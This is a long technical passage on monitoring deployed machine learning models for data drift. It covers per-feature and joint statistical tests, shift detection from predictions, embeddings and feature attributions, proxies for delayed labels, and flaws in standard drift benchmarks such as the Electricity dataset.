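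Validity checks come first and test all ten columns against a schema, a written set of rules about what the data must look like. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, treats data quality and feature drift as separate properties to monitor. The separation is useful here because a broken rule needs a repair, whereas someone has to judge whether a changed distribution matters. Most validity checks work row by row and use none of the false-alarm allowance for the statistical tests.

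Six columns get their own drift test. The credit score, debt payments, monthly income and loan amount are included because the model relies on them. The two of these that come from the bureau would also qualify because an outside company supplies them. The SHAP column understates income because its 24% share is split between two copies. Taking the top four columns by SHAP share would have included both copies and left out the loan amount. The verification flag is included despite its 1% share because a failure of the service could raise nearly everyone's estimated risk by 10 points. The sales channel is included because it marks a change of population.

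Employer is the hardest column to decide how to track. The model uses it, but 2,000 rows spread over hundreds of names are too few for a useful test. A monitor that tracks only unseen names could miss a shift between known employers, such as one caused by layoffs at a large local factory. A lender that depends on a few big employers should add a test on industry groups.

The joint test uses four numbers per row: the credit score and the logarithms of debt payments, monthly income and loan amount. Their combinations matter most in lending, since the same debt is a greater burden on a smaller income. The test leaves out the verification flag and the channel because they already have their own tests and would add noise to this one. With 2,000 rows in each window, exact MMD needs a kernel matrix of 16 million entries. This fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, so the lender can try several bandwidths.

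The joint test can catch faults that the validity checks and the six drift tests miss. Suppose a record-matching error assigns each applicant's debt payments to someone else. Every column keeps its distribution and every value is valid, but the correlation between debt and income disappears. If the correlation between their logarithms was 0.5, and both logarithms are normal with equal spread, the distribution of the debt-to-income ratio changes enough to give a KS distance of 0.083, about twice the 5% critical value of 0.043. A lender that doesn't want to run MMD could add that ratio as a seventh column, though the joint test also covers the broken link between debt payments and the credit score.

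The extra test makes a shift in a single column harder to detect. Suppose the lender accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm per week. If the tests on the six columns share the full 5%, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one numeric column has a 70% chance of being detected. If the joint test uses half of the 5%, that chance falls to 62%. This loss seems reasonable for a lender that joins data from several sources, but not for one with a single, well-tested source.

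The list of tracked features will need revision as the model and its suppliers change. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which tracks topics in social media posts, proves a limit on false alarms that applies to such revisions. Each tracked feature i gets its own false-alarm level α_i. If the levels always add up to α, the chance of any false alarm after the latest revision is at most α, even if the data prompted the revision. The guarantee requires tests that remain valid however often one looks at them, and ordinary weekly p-values don't meet this requirement. It also restarts with each revision, so frequent revisions weaken it.

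If a recession makes applicants with the same inputs, from the same channels, more likely to default, none of the three layers will detect the change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on automated risk decisions, accordingly treats feature drift as evidence about whether the current population resembles the training population, but not as evidence that the model's decisions are still reliable.

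## Adding predictions, internal representations and delayed labels

The lender's monitor can also compare numbers that the model computes from the application columns, such as the predicted probability of default, the values inside a neural network or the SHAP value of each feature. These numbers are functions of the inputs, so they can't contain evidence of drift that the inputs lack, but a test on them can have more statistical power. A test on ten numbers has much less noise to overcome than a test on hundreds of columns, provided the ten numbers keep most of the evidence. To find pure concept drift, however, the lender needs outcomes or something that depends on them.

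### What the predictions reveal

The model's prediction retained all the evidence of the dependence change in example (a), which per-feature tests could not detect, but contained no evidence of the pure concept drift in example (b).

Label drift is the case in which predictions are most informative. Cases with the same outcome then have the same distribution of inputs as before, so the model classifies them in the same way. If ŷ is the predicted class,

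P(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ|y) · P(y)

and only P(y) changes. The probabilities P(ŷ|y) form the model's confusion matrix. If the matrix is invertible, two different outcome distributions can't give the same distribution of predictions, so any label drift must change the predictions. This is the basis of black-box shift detection, which compares a model's outputs in the two windows and doesn't require any knowledge of how the model works.

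With a yes-or-no outcome, the share of cases the model flags changes by (a − b) times the change in the share of positive outcomes, where a is the share of actual positives it flags and b is the share of actual negatives it flags. Suppose the share of defaulters rises from 10% to 20%. A model that flags 90% of defaulters and 10% of other applicants will flag 26% of applicants instead of 18%. A model that flags 60% of defaulters and 40% of other applicants will flag 44% instead of 42%, and a monitor needs over twenty times as many rows to detect this smaller change.

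Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove a similar result for several classes. As a model gets worse, some label drifts affect its predictions less and less. They also randomly corrupted the predictions of models on 21 datasets, and the test detected fewer shifts as the corruption increased.

### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested whether black-box shift detection also works for other kinds of drift. They used two image collections with ten classes each: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers before testing, and compared several ways of doing so:

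- 32 principal components, or 32 random weighted sums of the pixels
- 32 numbers from the encoder of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it (both trained and untrained)
- the ten class probabilities ("softmax outputs") from an image classifier
- only the class that the classifier considered most likely

For lists of numbers, they ran either a KS test on each number with the Bonferroni correction or a single MMD test on all of them. They used a chi-square test for the predicted class and a binomial test for a domain classifier. All tests used the 5% significance level. The samples from the shifted data ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but they ran MMD on at most 1,000 because of the computation it required. They repeated each comparison on five random splits of the data.

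The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected, averaged over all shifts and both collections.

| Numbers tested | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Principal components | KS | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Untrained encoder | KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Softmax outputs | KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
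| Predicted class | chi-square | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| Untrained encoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |

KS tests on the softmax outputs were the best method overall. At 1,000 images they detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 54% for KS tests on raw pixels and 61% for the best MMD variant. At 10,000 images their lead over raw pixels shrank to seven percentage points, so the method is most useful when data are scarce. Testing only the predicted class worked less well than testing raw pixels, which suggests that a monitor should record the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted class.

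These figures are averages over real shifts, so they estimate power. Rabanser and colleagues call them detection accuracy and treat 0.5 as chance level, but a test at the 5% level would detect about 5% of shifts by chance, so 0.41 is far better than guessing.

The averages also hide large differences between shifts. These are the results at 1,000 images for the best KS variant and the best MMD variant:

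| Shift | Softmax outputs, KS | Untrained encoder, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise: small, medium, large | 0.10, 0.23, 0.87 | 0.07, 0.30, 1.00 |
| Rotating, moving and enlarging images: small, medium, large | 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.87 |
| Adversarial changes, designed to make a classifier err | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Removing images of one class | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Medium image changes plus removal of one class | 1.00 | 0.87 |
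| Only one class left, plus medium image changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each figure averages cases in which the shift affected 10%, 50% and 100% of the relevant images. Black-box shift detection was designed for label drift, such as the removal of images of one class, but the test detected that removal only 40% of the time. This is probably because the drift was often tiny. Removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share from 10% to about 9.1%. The large advantage on adversarial changes is less surprising, because those changes are meant to alter a classifier's outputs.

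The tests also detected two shifts that did no apparent harm. The first was in COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The reference images came from angles of 0 to 175 degrees and the current ones from 180 to 355, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The second was between MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers had generally assumed to come from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, which are more open and centred than the training sixes and lack their slight lean to the right. A separate KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

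Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any method that compresses the inputs can miss drift, because many different images produce the same short list of numbers. They expect such misses to happen rarely by accident, but say their approach does not defend against worst-case adversarial attacks. An attacker who knows the classifier could look for inputs that leave its output distribution unchanged. A 2026 study, covered in the discussion of deployment streams, reproduced part of the comparison.

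### The opposite result on tables

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt got nearly the reverse result on their 21 tabular datasets. With 1,000 rows, KS tests on the softmax outputs had an accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.69 for KS tests on the input columns. (Their figures include one comparison without drift for each dataset.)

The type of data probably explains much of the difference. You can learn little about what is in a photograph from a single pixel, while a column such as income is meaningful on its own and can drift by itself. The classifiers also differed. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt trained each model on just 1,000 rows, and predictions from a weak model are less sensitive to drift.

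The two approaches detected different shifts. When most of the drift was in the outcome, because the researchers had removed part of the largest class, the softmax outputs detected 23% of shifts and the input columns 11%. When they kept only the half of the rows closest to the smallest class, the softmax outputs detected 44% and the input columns 100%. Running both sets of tests raised overall accuracy to 0.75, though some of that gain came from calibrating the threshold to each dataset rather than from adding the predictions.

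For a lender, then, testing the model's predictions is useful alongside the column tests but is a poor replacement for them. If the outcome is yes-or-no, this adds only one test, because the two class probabilities sum to 1 and a second test would repeat the first.

### Internal representations

For images and text, the raw inputs are pixels or words, so a monitor needs other features to track. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers at each layer. The list just before the final layer, called an embedding, contains everything the network uses to make its prediction. ResNet-18, the network in *Failing Loudly*, normally produces embeddings of 512 numbers. A monitor can save each row's embedding and run MMD on the embeddings, or run KS tests on their first few principal components.

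The prediction is a function of the embedding, so the embedding keeps at least as much evidence of drift as the prediction does. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find fractures in X-ray images and then buys a new scanner. If the model flags the same share of patients with the same confidence, its predictions won't reveal the change, but its embeddings may. However, testing the embedding's many numbers separately reduces power. With the Bonferroni correction, a KS test on one of 512 embedding values needs a p-value below about 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for one of ten softmax outputs. An embedding can also lose a change entirely, because training tends to remove information that doesn't help with the task.

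Rabanser and colleagues tested encoders rather than classifier embeddings, so their experiment only indirectly supports tracking those embeddings. Encoders were the best option for MMD, and the untrained one did slightly better than the trained one (0.61 against 0.59). This suggests the benefit came from the encoder's structure and compression rather than from anything it learned about the images.

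Embeddings from different versions of a network are not comparable, because retraining can change what each number represents. After every model update, the team has to run the reference rows through the new version, or the monitor will report the update as drift. The same applies to predictions and feature attributions.

### Feature attributions

Feature drift is a change in the distribution of a column's values, while attribution drift is a change in how much the column contributes to the predictions. Nigenda and colleagues describe attribution drift as an influential feature losing its influence or an uninfluential one gaining it. SageMaker Model Monitor can raise an alarm when the attribution of one feature, or the relative importance of several, moves past a threshold.

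*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more detailed comparison, which computes the SHAP values of every row and then trains a domain classifier on those values instead of the features.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that two rows with different predictions must have different attributions, because a row's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. So if the monitor keeps the average fixed at its reference value, any drift in the predictions also changes the joint distribution of the attributions.

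The reverse doesn't hold, because feature contributions can change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. Suppose a model adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the sums have the same distribution as before, but the first feature contributes more and the second less.

The table compares what separate tests on features, attributions and predictions can detect in four cases:

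| Change | Features | Attributions | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature the model ignores shifts | yes | no | no |
| Two features swap ranges, and the model adds them | yes | yes | no |
| Two features become correlated, and the model multiplies them | no | yes | yes |
| Two features become correlated, and the model adds them | no | no | yes |

Mougan and colleagues tested the first three cases with 50,000 rows per sample. In the third, the correlation between two normally distributed features rose from 0 to 0.2. KS tests on the features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Tests on the predictions also detected this change, but the attributions could also show which features were involved. In a related experiment with a third feature that hadn't drifted, the classifier gave weight to the attributions of the two correlated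 features and almost none to the third.

The last row of the table is a constructed case in which attributions do worse than predictions. When a model takes a weighted sum of independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is a_j·(x_j − μ_j), where a_j is its weight and μ_j its reference mean. This only shifts and rescales the feature, so a KS test gives the same result for both. With two features, each with a weight and variance of 1, a correlation of 0.2 raises the variance of the prediction from 2 to 2.4, but each attribution keeps its distribution. Mougan and colleagues state that attributions change in this case too. Their claim requires either a version of SHAP that re-estimates the correlations from current data or a joint test on the attributions.

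Mougan and colleagues also applied their method to US census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes over 20 minutes, then compared its attributions there with those for other states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. The comparison shows where attributions differed, but not whether predictions were worse there. They also say that their method can't detect concept drift.

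Attribution monitoring also assumes that the attributions describe the model correctly, which can stop being true as data drift. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* tested this assumption on a public set of card transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. The study trained an isolation forest, which scores how unusual each transaction is, on the first 60% of the data and applied it to four later windows. For each transaction, an explanation method identified five features as the largest contributors to the score. The study then replaced those five values with their training medians and measured how much the score changed. A large change means that the model relied on those features, as the explanation indicated.

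This measure fell by 9.1% between the first and last windows, although the ranking of the features stayed similar, with correlations above 0.8 between neighbouring windows. The ranking therefore didn't show that the explanations had become slightly less accurate. The explanations were still far better than chance, since replacing randomly chosen features changed the score much less.

The study also tested the old explanations on a retrained version of the model. They moved the new version's score only 72% to 77% as far as fresh explanations did, so a team should recompute its reference attributions after each update. The experiment used one dataset, one kind of model and one explanation method. It didn't use attribution drift to raise alarms, so it doesn't show how many drifts such a monitor would catch.

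### Monitoring while the labels are missing

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* lists seven kinds of proxy, or indirect evidence, that a team can use until outcomes arrive.

| Proxy | What the team tracks | Main blind spot | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | the model's outputs | concept drift that leaves the scores unchanged | almost none |
| Feature drift | the model's inputs | pure concept drift; it also flags harmless changes | almost none |
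| Confidence | how certain the model is | a model can be confident and wrong | almost none |
| Disagreement | differences between several models' predictions | errors that the models share | almost none, but retraining a model takes weeks or months |
| Operations | complaints, manual reviews, staff overrides | changes in season, policy or staffing look the same | days to weeks |
| Early outcomes | the first labels to arrive | early labels may be unrepresentative, and reporting may speed up or slow down | days to weeks |
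| Substitute labels | rule-based flags, outside alerts, anomaly scores | errors in the substitutes, which fraudsters can learn to avoid | almost none |

In example (b), an accuracy estimate based on the model's confidence is still 80% after the return rates swap, although the model's true accuracy is 20%.

The paper rates disagreement between models as moderately good at detecting changes in P(Y|X). That seems too generous for fixed models, because two fixed models disagree on the same share of cases as long as P(X) stays the same, even if P(Y|X) changes. Disagreement can reveal pure concept drift only if one of the models has learned from newer labels. Operational data, early outcomes and some substitute labels are more promising because they can contain information about what happened after the prediction. For instance, a customer complaint may follow directly from a wrong decision.

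These ratings are the judgement of the paper's author, who tested only score distribution, feature drift and confidence. The test used 590,540 card transactions over 182 days, divided into six 30-day windows. A logistic regression learned from the first window, and the author injected drift into the other five:

| Injected drift | Windows in which the proxies responded |
|---|---|
| Growing noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
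| Noise in the features, and 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

The result had to be zero because neither the features nor the model had changed. By the last window, the fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%, but all three proxies had the same values as they did without drift.

The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The monitor counted as responding if its overall score differed by more than 0.05 from its score for the same window without the injected drift, a comparison window that a production team never has. The noise was also easy to detect because it raised the feature PSI to about 13 times the value at which the signal reaches its limit. In the second scenario, the proxies reacted to the noise in the features, not to the flipped labels.

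The paper's more distinctive contribution is to treat old labels as weaker evidence. Its overall score combines how many recent decisions have known outcomes, how fresh those outcomes are, how well the model seems to perform and how closely the current data resemble the reference data. Freshness declines as e^(−0.02t), where t is the age of the labels in days, so it halves about every 35 days. Even without injected drift, the overall score fell below the paper's minimum of 0.5 by the fourth monitoring window. The rate of decline is a chosen setting rather than a finding, but the principle seems sound, because a dashboard without alarms is less reassuring if nobody has checked an outcome in four months.

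### What a small labelled sample adds

When outcomes are expensive to obtain, a team can pay for a few of them. For example, an expert can label an X-ray image today, or an investigator can call a cardholder. In example (b), suppose the retailer follows up 20 randomly chosen orders and raises an alarm if the model was right about 12 or fewer. If the model's accuracy is still 80%, the test will raise a false alarm 3.2% of the time. If the return rates have swapped and accuracy is 20%, the test will almost always detect the change, which the retailer couldn't do with any number of unlabelled orders.

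Smaller drops in accuracy take more labels to detect. Suppose the reference accuracy is 80% and well measured. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 30 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%, 110 for a fall to 70% and 420 for a fall to 75%. These numbers don't depend on how many features the model has. Rabanser and colleagues similarly report that they could estimate accuracy well by labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. For 10,000 images that means 10 to 100 labels. The upper end is safer because, at a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with labels on 100 randomly chosen images and over 9 with labels on 10.

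Accuracy can also stay the same while P(Y|X) changes. Suppose the return rates in example (b) rise from 80% to 90% for line A and from 20% to 30% for line B. The model is then right 90% of the time for A and 70% for B, which still averages 80%, but it predicts an overall return rate of 50% when the true rate is 60%. A team should therefore also compare the predicted probabilities with the outcomes, both overall and within bands of predicted risk. With 200 labels, the overall gap here would be about 3.5 standard errors.

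A domain classifier can use labels too. The team trains one classifier to tell the two periods apart using only the inputs, and a second using both inputs and outcomes. If the second is more accurate, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. In example (b), adding the outcome raises the best possible accuracy from 50% to 80%.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* ran this test on its card transactions. In each window, 54% to 70% of the features had drifted significantly, and a classifier could identify the period with 68% to 70% accuracy. Adding the fraud label left accuracy in that range, with an adjusted p-value of 0.806 in every window. A fraud classifier trained on the first period also did not perform significantly worse later. The study concludes that its data contain covariate drift without detectable concept drift.

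That conclusion is reasonable, but the domain-classifier test is not very sensitive when the outcome is rare. Fraud made up about 4% of transactions, so even if it had moved entirely to a different set of transactions, the label could have raised the classifier's accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. A partial change would have had a much smaller effect. For rare outcomes, comparing predicted and actual rates within risk bands is probably the better check.

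Any of these tests can mislead if the labeled cases are unrepresentative. If investigators look only at transactions the model flags, they will never see a new type of fraud that it misses. The sample should include some unflagged transactions, chosen at random. A team can still label more of the high-risk cases, as long as it weights each labeled case by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The team also has to save each prediction with an identifier so that it can match the prediction to its outcome later. In SageMaker Model Monitor, the user attaches the identifier and uploads the labels, and a separate job then joins the labels to the predictions before the monitor measures performance.

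A lender can't pay to learn the outcomes of new loans sooner, because the borrowers haven't had time to default. It can use early outcomes instead, but it has to compare loans of the same age, because newer loans have had less time to accumulate missed payments. Suppose 2% of borrowers used to miss a payment in their first three months, and the rate has risen to 3%. With 4,000 three-month-old loans in each window, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

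Extrapolating from early outcomes to final ones also assumes that the share reported early stays the same. If customers normally report 40% of frauds within a week, 60 reports in the first week imply 150 frauds in total. But if a new button in the bank's app has raised that share to 60%, the true total is 100. If 100 is also the usual total, the bank would mistake a change in reporting for an increase in fraud.

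## How deployment streams differ from benchmark streams

Most published comparisons of drift detectors use streams that researchers generated with a program or made by rearranging real data, so that they know exactly where each drift begins. Deployed monitors receive data in which several things change at once and nobody marks the changes. A detector's published false positive rate and power may therefore not hold in production.

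### How researchers build a test stream

A typical generator draws each row independently from a fixed distribution and switches to a different one only at chosen rows. Suppose it draws two numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and labels the row positive if their sum exceeds 1. At row 10,000, the cut-off rises to 1.2. P(X) stays the same, so this is pure concept drift, but the share of positive labels falls from 50% to 32%. If the generator had swapped the two labels instead, the share would have stayed at 50%, as in example (b).

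In benchmark streams, labels arrive immediately. In the usual procedure, called test-then-train or prequential evaluation, a model predicts a row's label, receives the true label and updates before the next row. Many detectors in this literature monitor only the model's error rate.

Researchers can also plant drift in real data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza et al., 2020) lists four common methods: moving values from one column to another, swapping the labels of two classes, merging classes, and sorting the rows by a column and then hiding that column.

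### What deployment adds

In live data, neighbouring rows tend to be alike. A standard test treats every row as independent, so it underestimates how much two windows can differ by chance. If each value in a column has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, a thousand rows determine the mean about as precisely as 333 independent rows. A test of means at the 5% level then raises false alarms in 26% of comparisons without drift. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9, the false alarm rate is 65%.

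Some columns also have a trend. Souza and colleagues give the example of a study of fish behaviour in which the water slowly warms. Any two windows differ in temperature, but the change may be too small to affect the fish.

When a stream has daily or weekly cycles, the null hypothesis of no drift is false even when nothing is wrong, because the distribution at noon, for example, differs from the distribution at midnight. Hinder and colleagues point out that whether data from the same source over the same period show drift can depend on the sampling frequency. For instance, a shop's sales data can show a daily cycle if sales are recorded hourly, but not if they are recorded once a day at noon. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) reports a weekly cycle in Airlines, a popular dataset of US flights, where the data from Friday to Sunday differ significantly from the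 rest of the week. A monitor that compared each day with the day before could raise an alarm every Friday.

Longer cycles bring back old states. December's shoppers differ from November's, but a model trained on several years of data has met them before. A test against a single reference window can't distinguish a familiar state from a new one. (How to choose windows that allow for cycles is a matter for the next section.)

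In deployment, the mix of customers may never stabilize. Suppose the share of customers from a new region starts at 20% and rises by half a percentage point a week. A test that compares neighbouring weeks, with 2,000 rows in each, has about a 7% chance of raising an alarm, barely above its false positive rate, even though the share reaches 46% after a year. Synthetic streams usually have a stable stretch before and after each drift, which makes the two windows being compared easier to tell apart.

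Late labels delay any detector that monitors errors, and labels often arrive for only some cases. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it raises its approval cut-off, the default rate among its labelled loans will probably fall, and a test on outcomes may report drift even though the applicants have not changed.

In that example, the lender's own decisions changed the data. Recommender systems have this problem constantly, because people mostly click on what the system shows them. After a model update, click counts can shift even when customers' tastes haven't. A synthetic stream doesn't react to predictions, so testing a detector on one doesn't show whether it can separate the model's effects from changes in the outside world.

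A two-sample test assumes that both windows contain the same columns, measured in the same way. Pipeline faults and planned changes to a table both violate this assumption. *OEBench* (2023), a benchmark of 55 real-world streams, covers columns that appear or disappear, as well as drift and outliers. Gaps in recording can also look like drift. Souza and colleagues work with traps that record mosquitoes as they fly past a sensor. One species abruptly stops flying at dawn and resumes at dusk, by which time the temperature and the insects' flight have changed. Without timestamps, the records would appear to jump for no reason.

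### What is wrong with the Electricity dataset

A benchmark that uses real data is not necessarily realistic. Electricity is probably the most popular real dataset in this field. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, and the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. More than 40 drift experiments had used it by January 2013, according to *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013).

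Researchers usually judged a detector on this dataset by the accuracy of a classifier that restarts after each alarm. Žliobaitė showed that a detector can score well on this measure even when its alarms are useless. The price falls in 58% of the records, so always predicting "down" is right 58% of the time. Repeating the previous label would be right 51% of the time if the labels were independent (0.58² + 0.42²), but it is right 85% of the time because prices rise and fall in long runs.

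A classifier can ignore all inputs and predict the most common label since its last restart. Its accuracy is 58% if it never restarts and 85% if it restarts after every row. When random alarms trigger the restarts, accuracy rises with the number of alarms, even though they are unrelated to drift.

Of the 17 published accuracies on Electricity that Žliobaitė collected, 11 were below 85.3%, the accuracy of simply repeating the last label. The detectors in those studies may still have found drift, but their accuracy on Electricity is poor evidence that they did.

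Nobody has a complete list of the true drifts in the Electricity dataset. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) found that adding a detector improved accuracy on this dataset, but couldn't determine whether the detector had found abrupt changes or an accumulation of gradual ones. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) plotted its own model's error rate on the data and found no major change, whereas a 2004 study had found several abrupt drifts. The newer model adapts as it processes the data, which may explain the difference. In a simulation in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018), a model's error rate fell while the drift continued, because the model was catching up. Because an error rate depends on the model as well as the data, it is an unreliable way to date a drift.

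One drift has a known date and cause. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* reports that wholesale trading between neighbouring regions began on 2 May, when three previously constant columns started to vary. Almost any check on those columns would have caught the drift.

*AIBL* (2026) still uses the Electricity dataset to test an online learning method. It notes that the dataset has no ground-truth drift markers, so it reports prediction accuracy and does not claim to measure recovery from particular drifts.

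### The other popular datasets

Souza and colleagues reviewed more than 150 papers from two decades and found that the field relied on about 15 real-world datasets. Two others have the same problem as Electricity. In each case, repeating the last label beat a naive Bayes classifier that restarted when a drift detector called DDM raised an alarm:

| Dataset | Repeating the last label | Naive Bayes with DDM |
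|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Forest Covertype | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Poker-hand | 74.5% | 62.0% |

The Poker-hand stream should contain no drift, because hands dealt from a shuffled deck are independent. In the original file, predicting that each hand has the same label as the one before is right 43% of the time, as expected for independent hands. The version distributed with MOA, a widely used software package for data streams, has the rows in a different order, and the same method is right 75% of the time. Souza and colleagues could not find out why. Any time structure in that version comes from the reordering.

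With so few datasets, the choice of datasets can also decide the result. Souza and colleagues compared DDM with another detector, CUSUM, on three sets of three datasets. DDM did better on one set, CUSUM did better on another, and they were about equal on the third.

To get real measurements with known drifts, Souza and colleagues built 11 new streams from their mosquito sensor. Temperature affects how fast the insects beat their wings, so they recorded insects at many temperatures, sorted the records to create abrupt, gradual or recurring temperature changes, and left temperature out of the data. They shuffled the records within each temperature to remove other sources of drift. One of the 11 streams instead contains all 905,145 records in random order and should have no drift. It allows a direct count of false alarms from detectors that monitor the error rate of a naive Bayes classifier:

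| Detector | Alarms without drift | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA | 0 | 46.0% |
| DDM | 3 | 45.8% |
| Page–Hinkley | 52 | 47.2% |
| SEED | 98 | 46.9% |
| CUSUM | 155 | 48.4% |
| ADWIN | 237 | 49.9% |
| STEPD | 444 | 48.8% |

STEPD, which compares the classifier's recent accuracy with its overall accuracy, raised an alarm about every 2,000 rows. Some of these alarms may have occurred because a classifier's error rate changes while it is still learning. The three detectors with the most false alarms also had the three highest accuracies, so Žliobaitė's point also holds on this stream, which has no autocorrelation.

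On a stream with five abrupt temperature changes, STEPD detected all five but raised 28 alarms. Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their streams lack timestamps and are "semi-real" because the team sorted and shuffled the data.

### Planting drift in real data

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) makes three criticisms of earlier evaluations: synthetic streams are too simple, different studies use incompatible measures, and researchers often tune a detector on the same data they test it on.

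An alternative benchmark starts with seven real datasets, including Electricity and Forest Covertype. It shuffles the rows to remove any existing drift, then plants one drift at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. An alarm counts as correct if it comes between the start of the drift and a deadline after its end. The benchmark repeats this 50 times for each dataset and type of drift, and tunes each detector only on the six datasets not being tested. The score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifts detected.

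The table gives the average rank of three of the 14 detectors on abrupt drifts, where 1 is best. ABCD(X) monitors the features, while the versions of SEED and STEPD tested here monitor a classifier's errors.

| Planted drift | SEED | STEPD | ABCD(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns change places | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Rows above one column's median disappear | 4.4 | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| One class becomes rarer | 3.9 | 4.3 | 13.1 |
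| One class takes another's label | 1.1 | 2.4 | 13.1 |

ABCD(X) could not detect the change in the last row, because relabelling a class leaves the inputs unchanged. Its result in the second row is more surprising. It ranked near the bottom when half of one column's range vanished, although Cerqueira and colleagues say that detectors without labels do better on changes to the features. For a continuous column, that drift produces a KS distance of 0.5, which a per-feature test would detect from 50 rows per window. This fits the earlier finding that joint methods can miss a large change confined to one column.

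Tuning may explain why STEPD ranks high yet raised 444 false alarms in the mosquito data. It ran there with mostly default settings, and Cerqueira and colleagues attribute much of its success to tuning. Results also depend on how a study counts alarms. If a detector raises six alarms after one drift, ordinary recall counts six successes, so Cerqueira and colleagues also report a version that counts one. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) also criticize studies for leaving the meaning of an alarm ambiguous, and propose measuring accuracy, speed and stability separately.

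Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffling removes the data's time structure and that their detectors receive every label immediately. Shuffling the Electricity dataset addresses Žliobaitė's objection, but it also removes the cycles and runs that make live data hard to monitor.

The best argument for planted drift is that no other source of ground truth is exact. An event like the opening of trade on 2 May can date one drift, but it can't establish that the data were stable the rest of the time, and a false positive rate can only be measured on stable stretches. Testing whether retraining after an alarm improves the model doesn't establish that the alarm was correct, since retraining after random alarms can improve it too. This is a convincing reason to use planted drift to compare which drifts different methods can detect, but not to expect the same number of false alarms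 in production. A team has to estimate that number from its own data in their original order.

### The Trendyol study

Pullu and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence by testing detectors on synthetic streams, the images from *Failing Loudly*, and a table from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. They artificially added drift to the Trendyol table.

#### Synthetic streams with constant inputs

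The synthetic part used 20 streams from Harvard Dataverse, a public data repository. They come from five generators, and each has three planted changes in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays constant. The tests compared the first half of each stream with the second. The joint tests and one set of KS tests received the inputs together with the true class label. Each test detected either all of a generator's streams or none:

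| Test | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (exact and with random Fourier features), sliced Wasserstein, KS on random projections | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KS on each column, including the label, with Bonferroni | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Conventional per-feature tests (PSI, chi-square and others) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The conventional tests succeeded on Random Tree only because of a flaw in the generator, which rescales the label column at each change. The KS results suggest that the share of each class changed in SEA and STAGGER, as can happen when a cut-off moves, but not in SINE and MIXED, as can happen when labels are swapped. If so, the joint tests succeeded on SINE and MIXED by detecting a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Pullu and colleagues are more cautious, saying that only a further experiment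 that tests the inputs and the label separately, and also shuffles the labels, could settle the question.

The joint tests had 100% recall, but so would a test that always raises an alarm. Elsewhere in the study, sliced Wasserstein with its fixed threshold raised an alarm in 50% to 100% of comparisons between images without any shift. MMD with random Fourier features did so in about 5% of comparisons in the same check.

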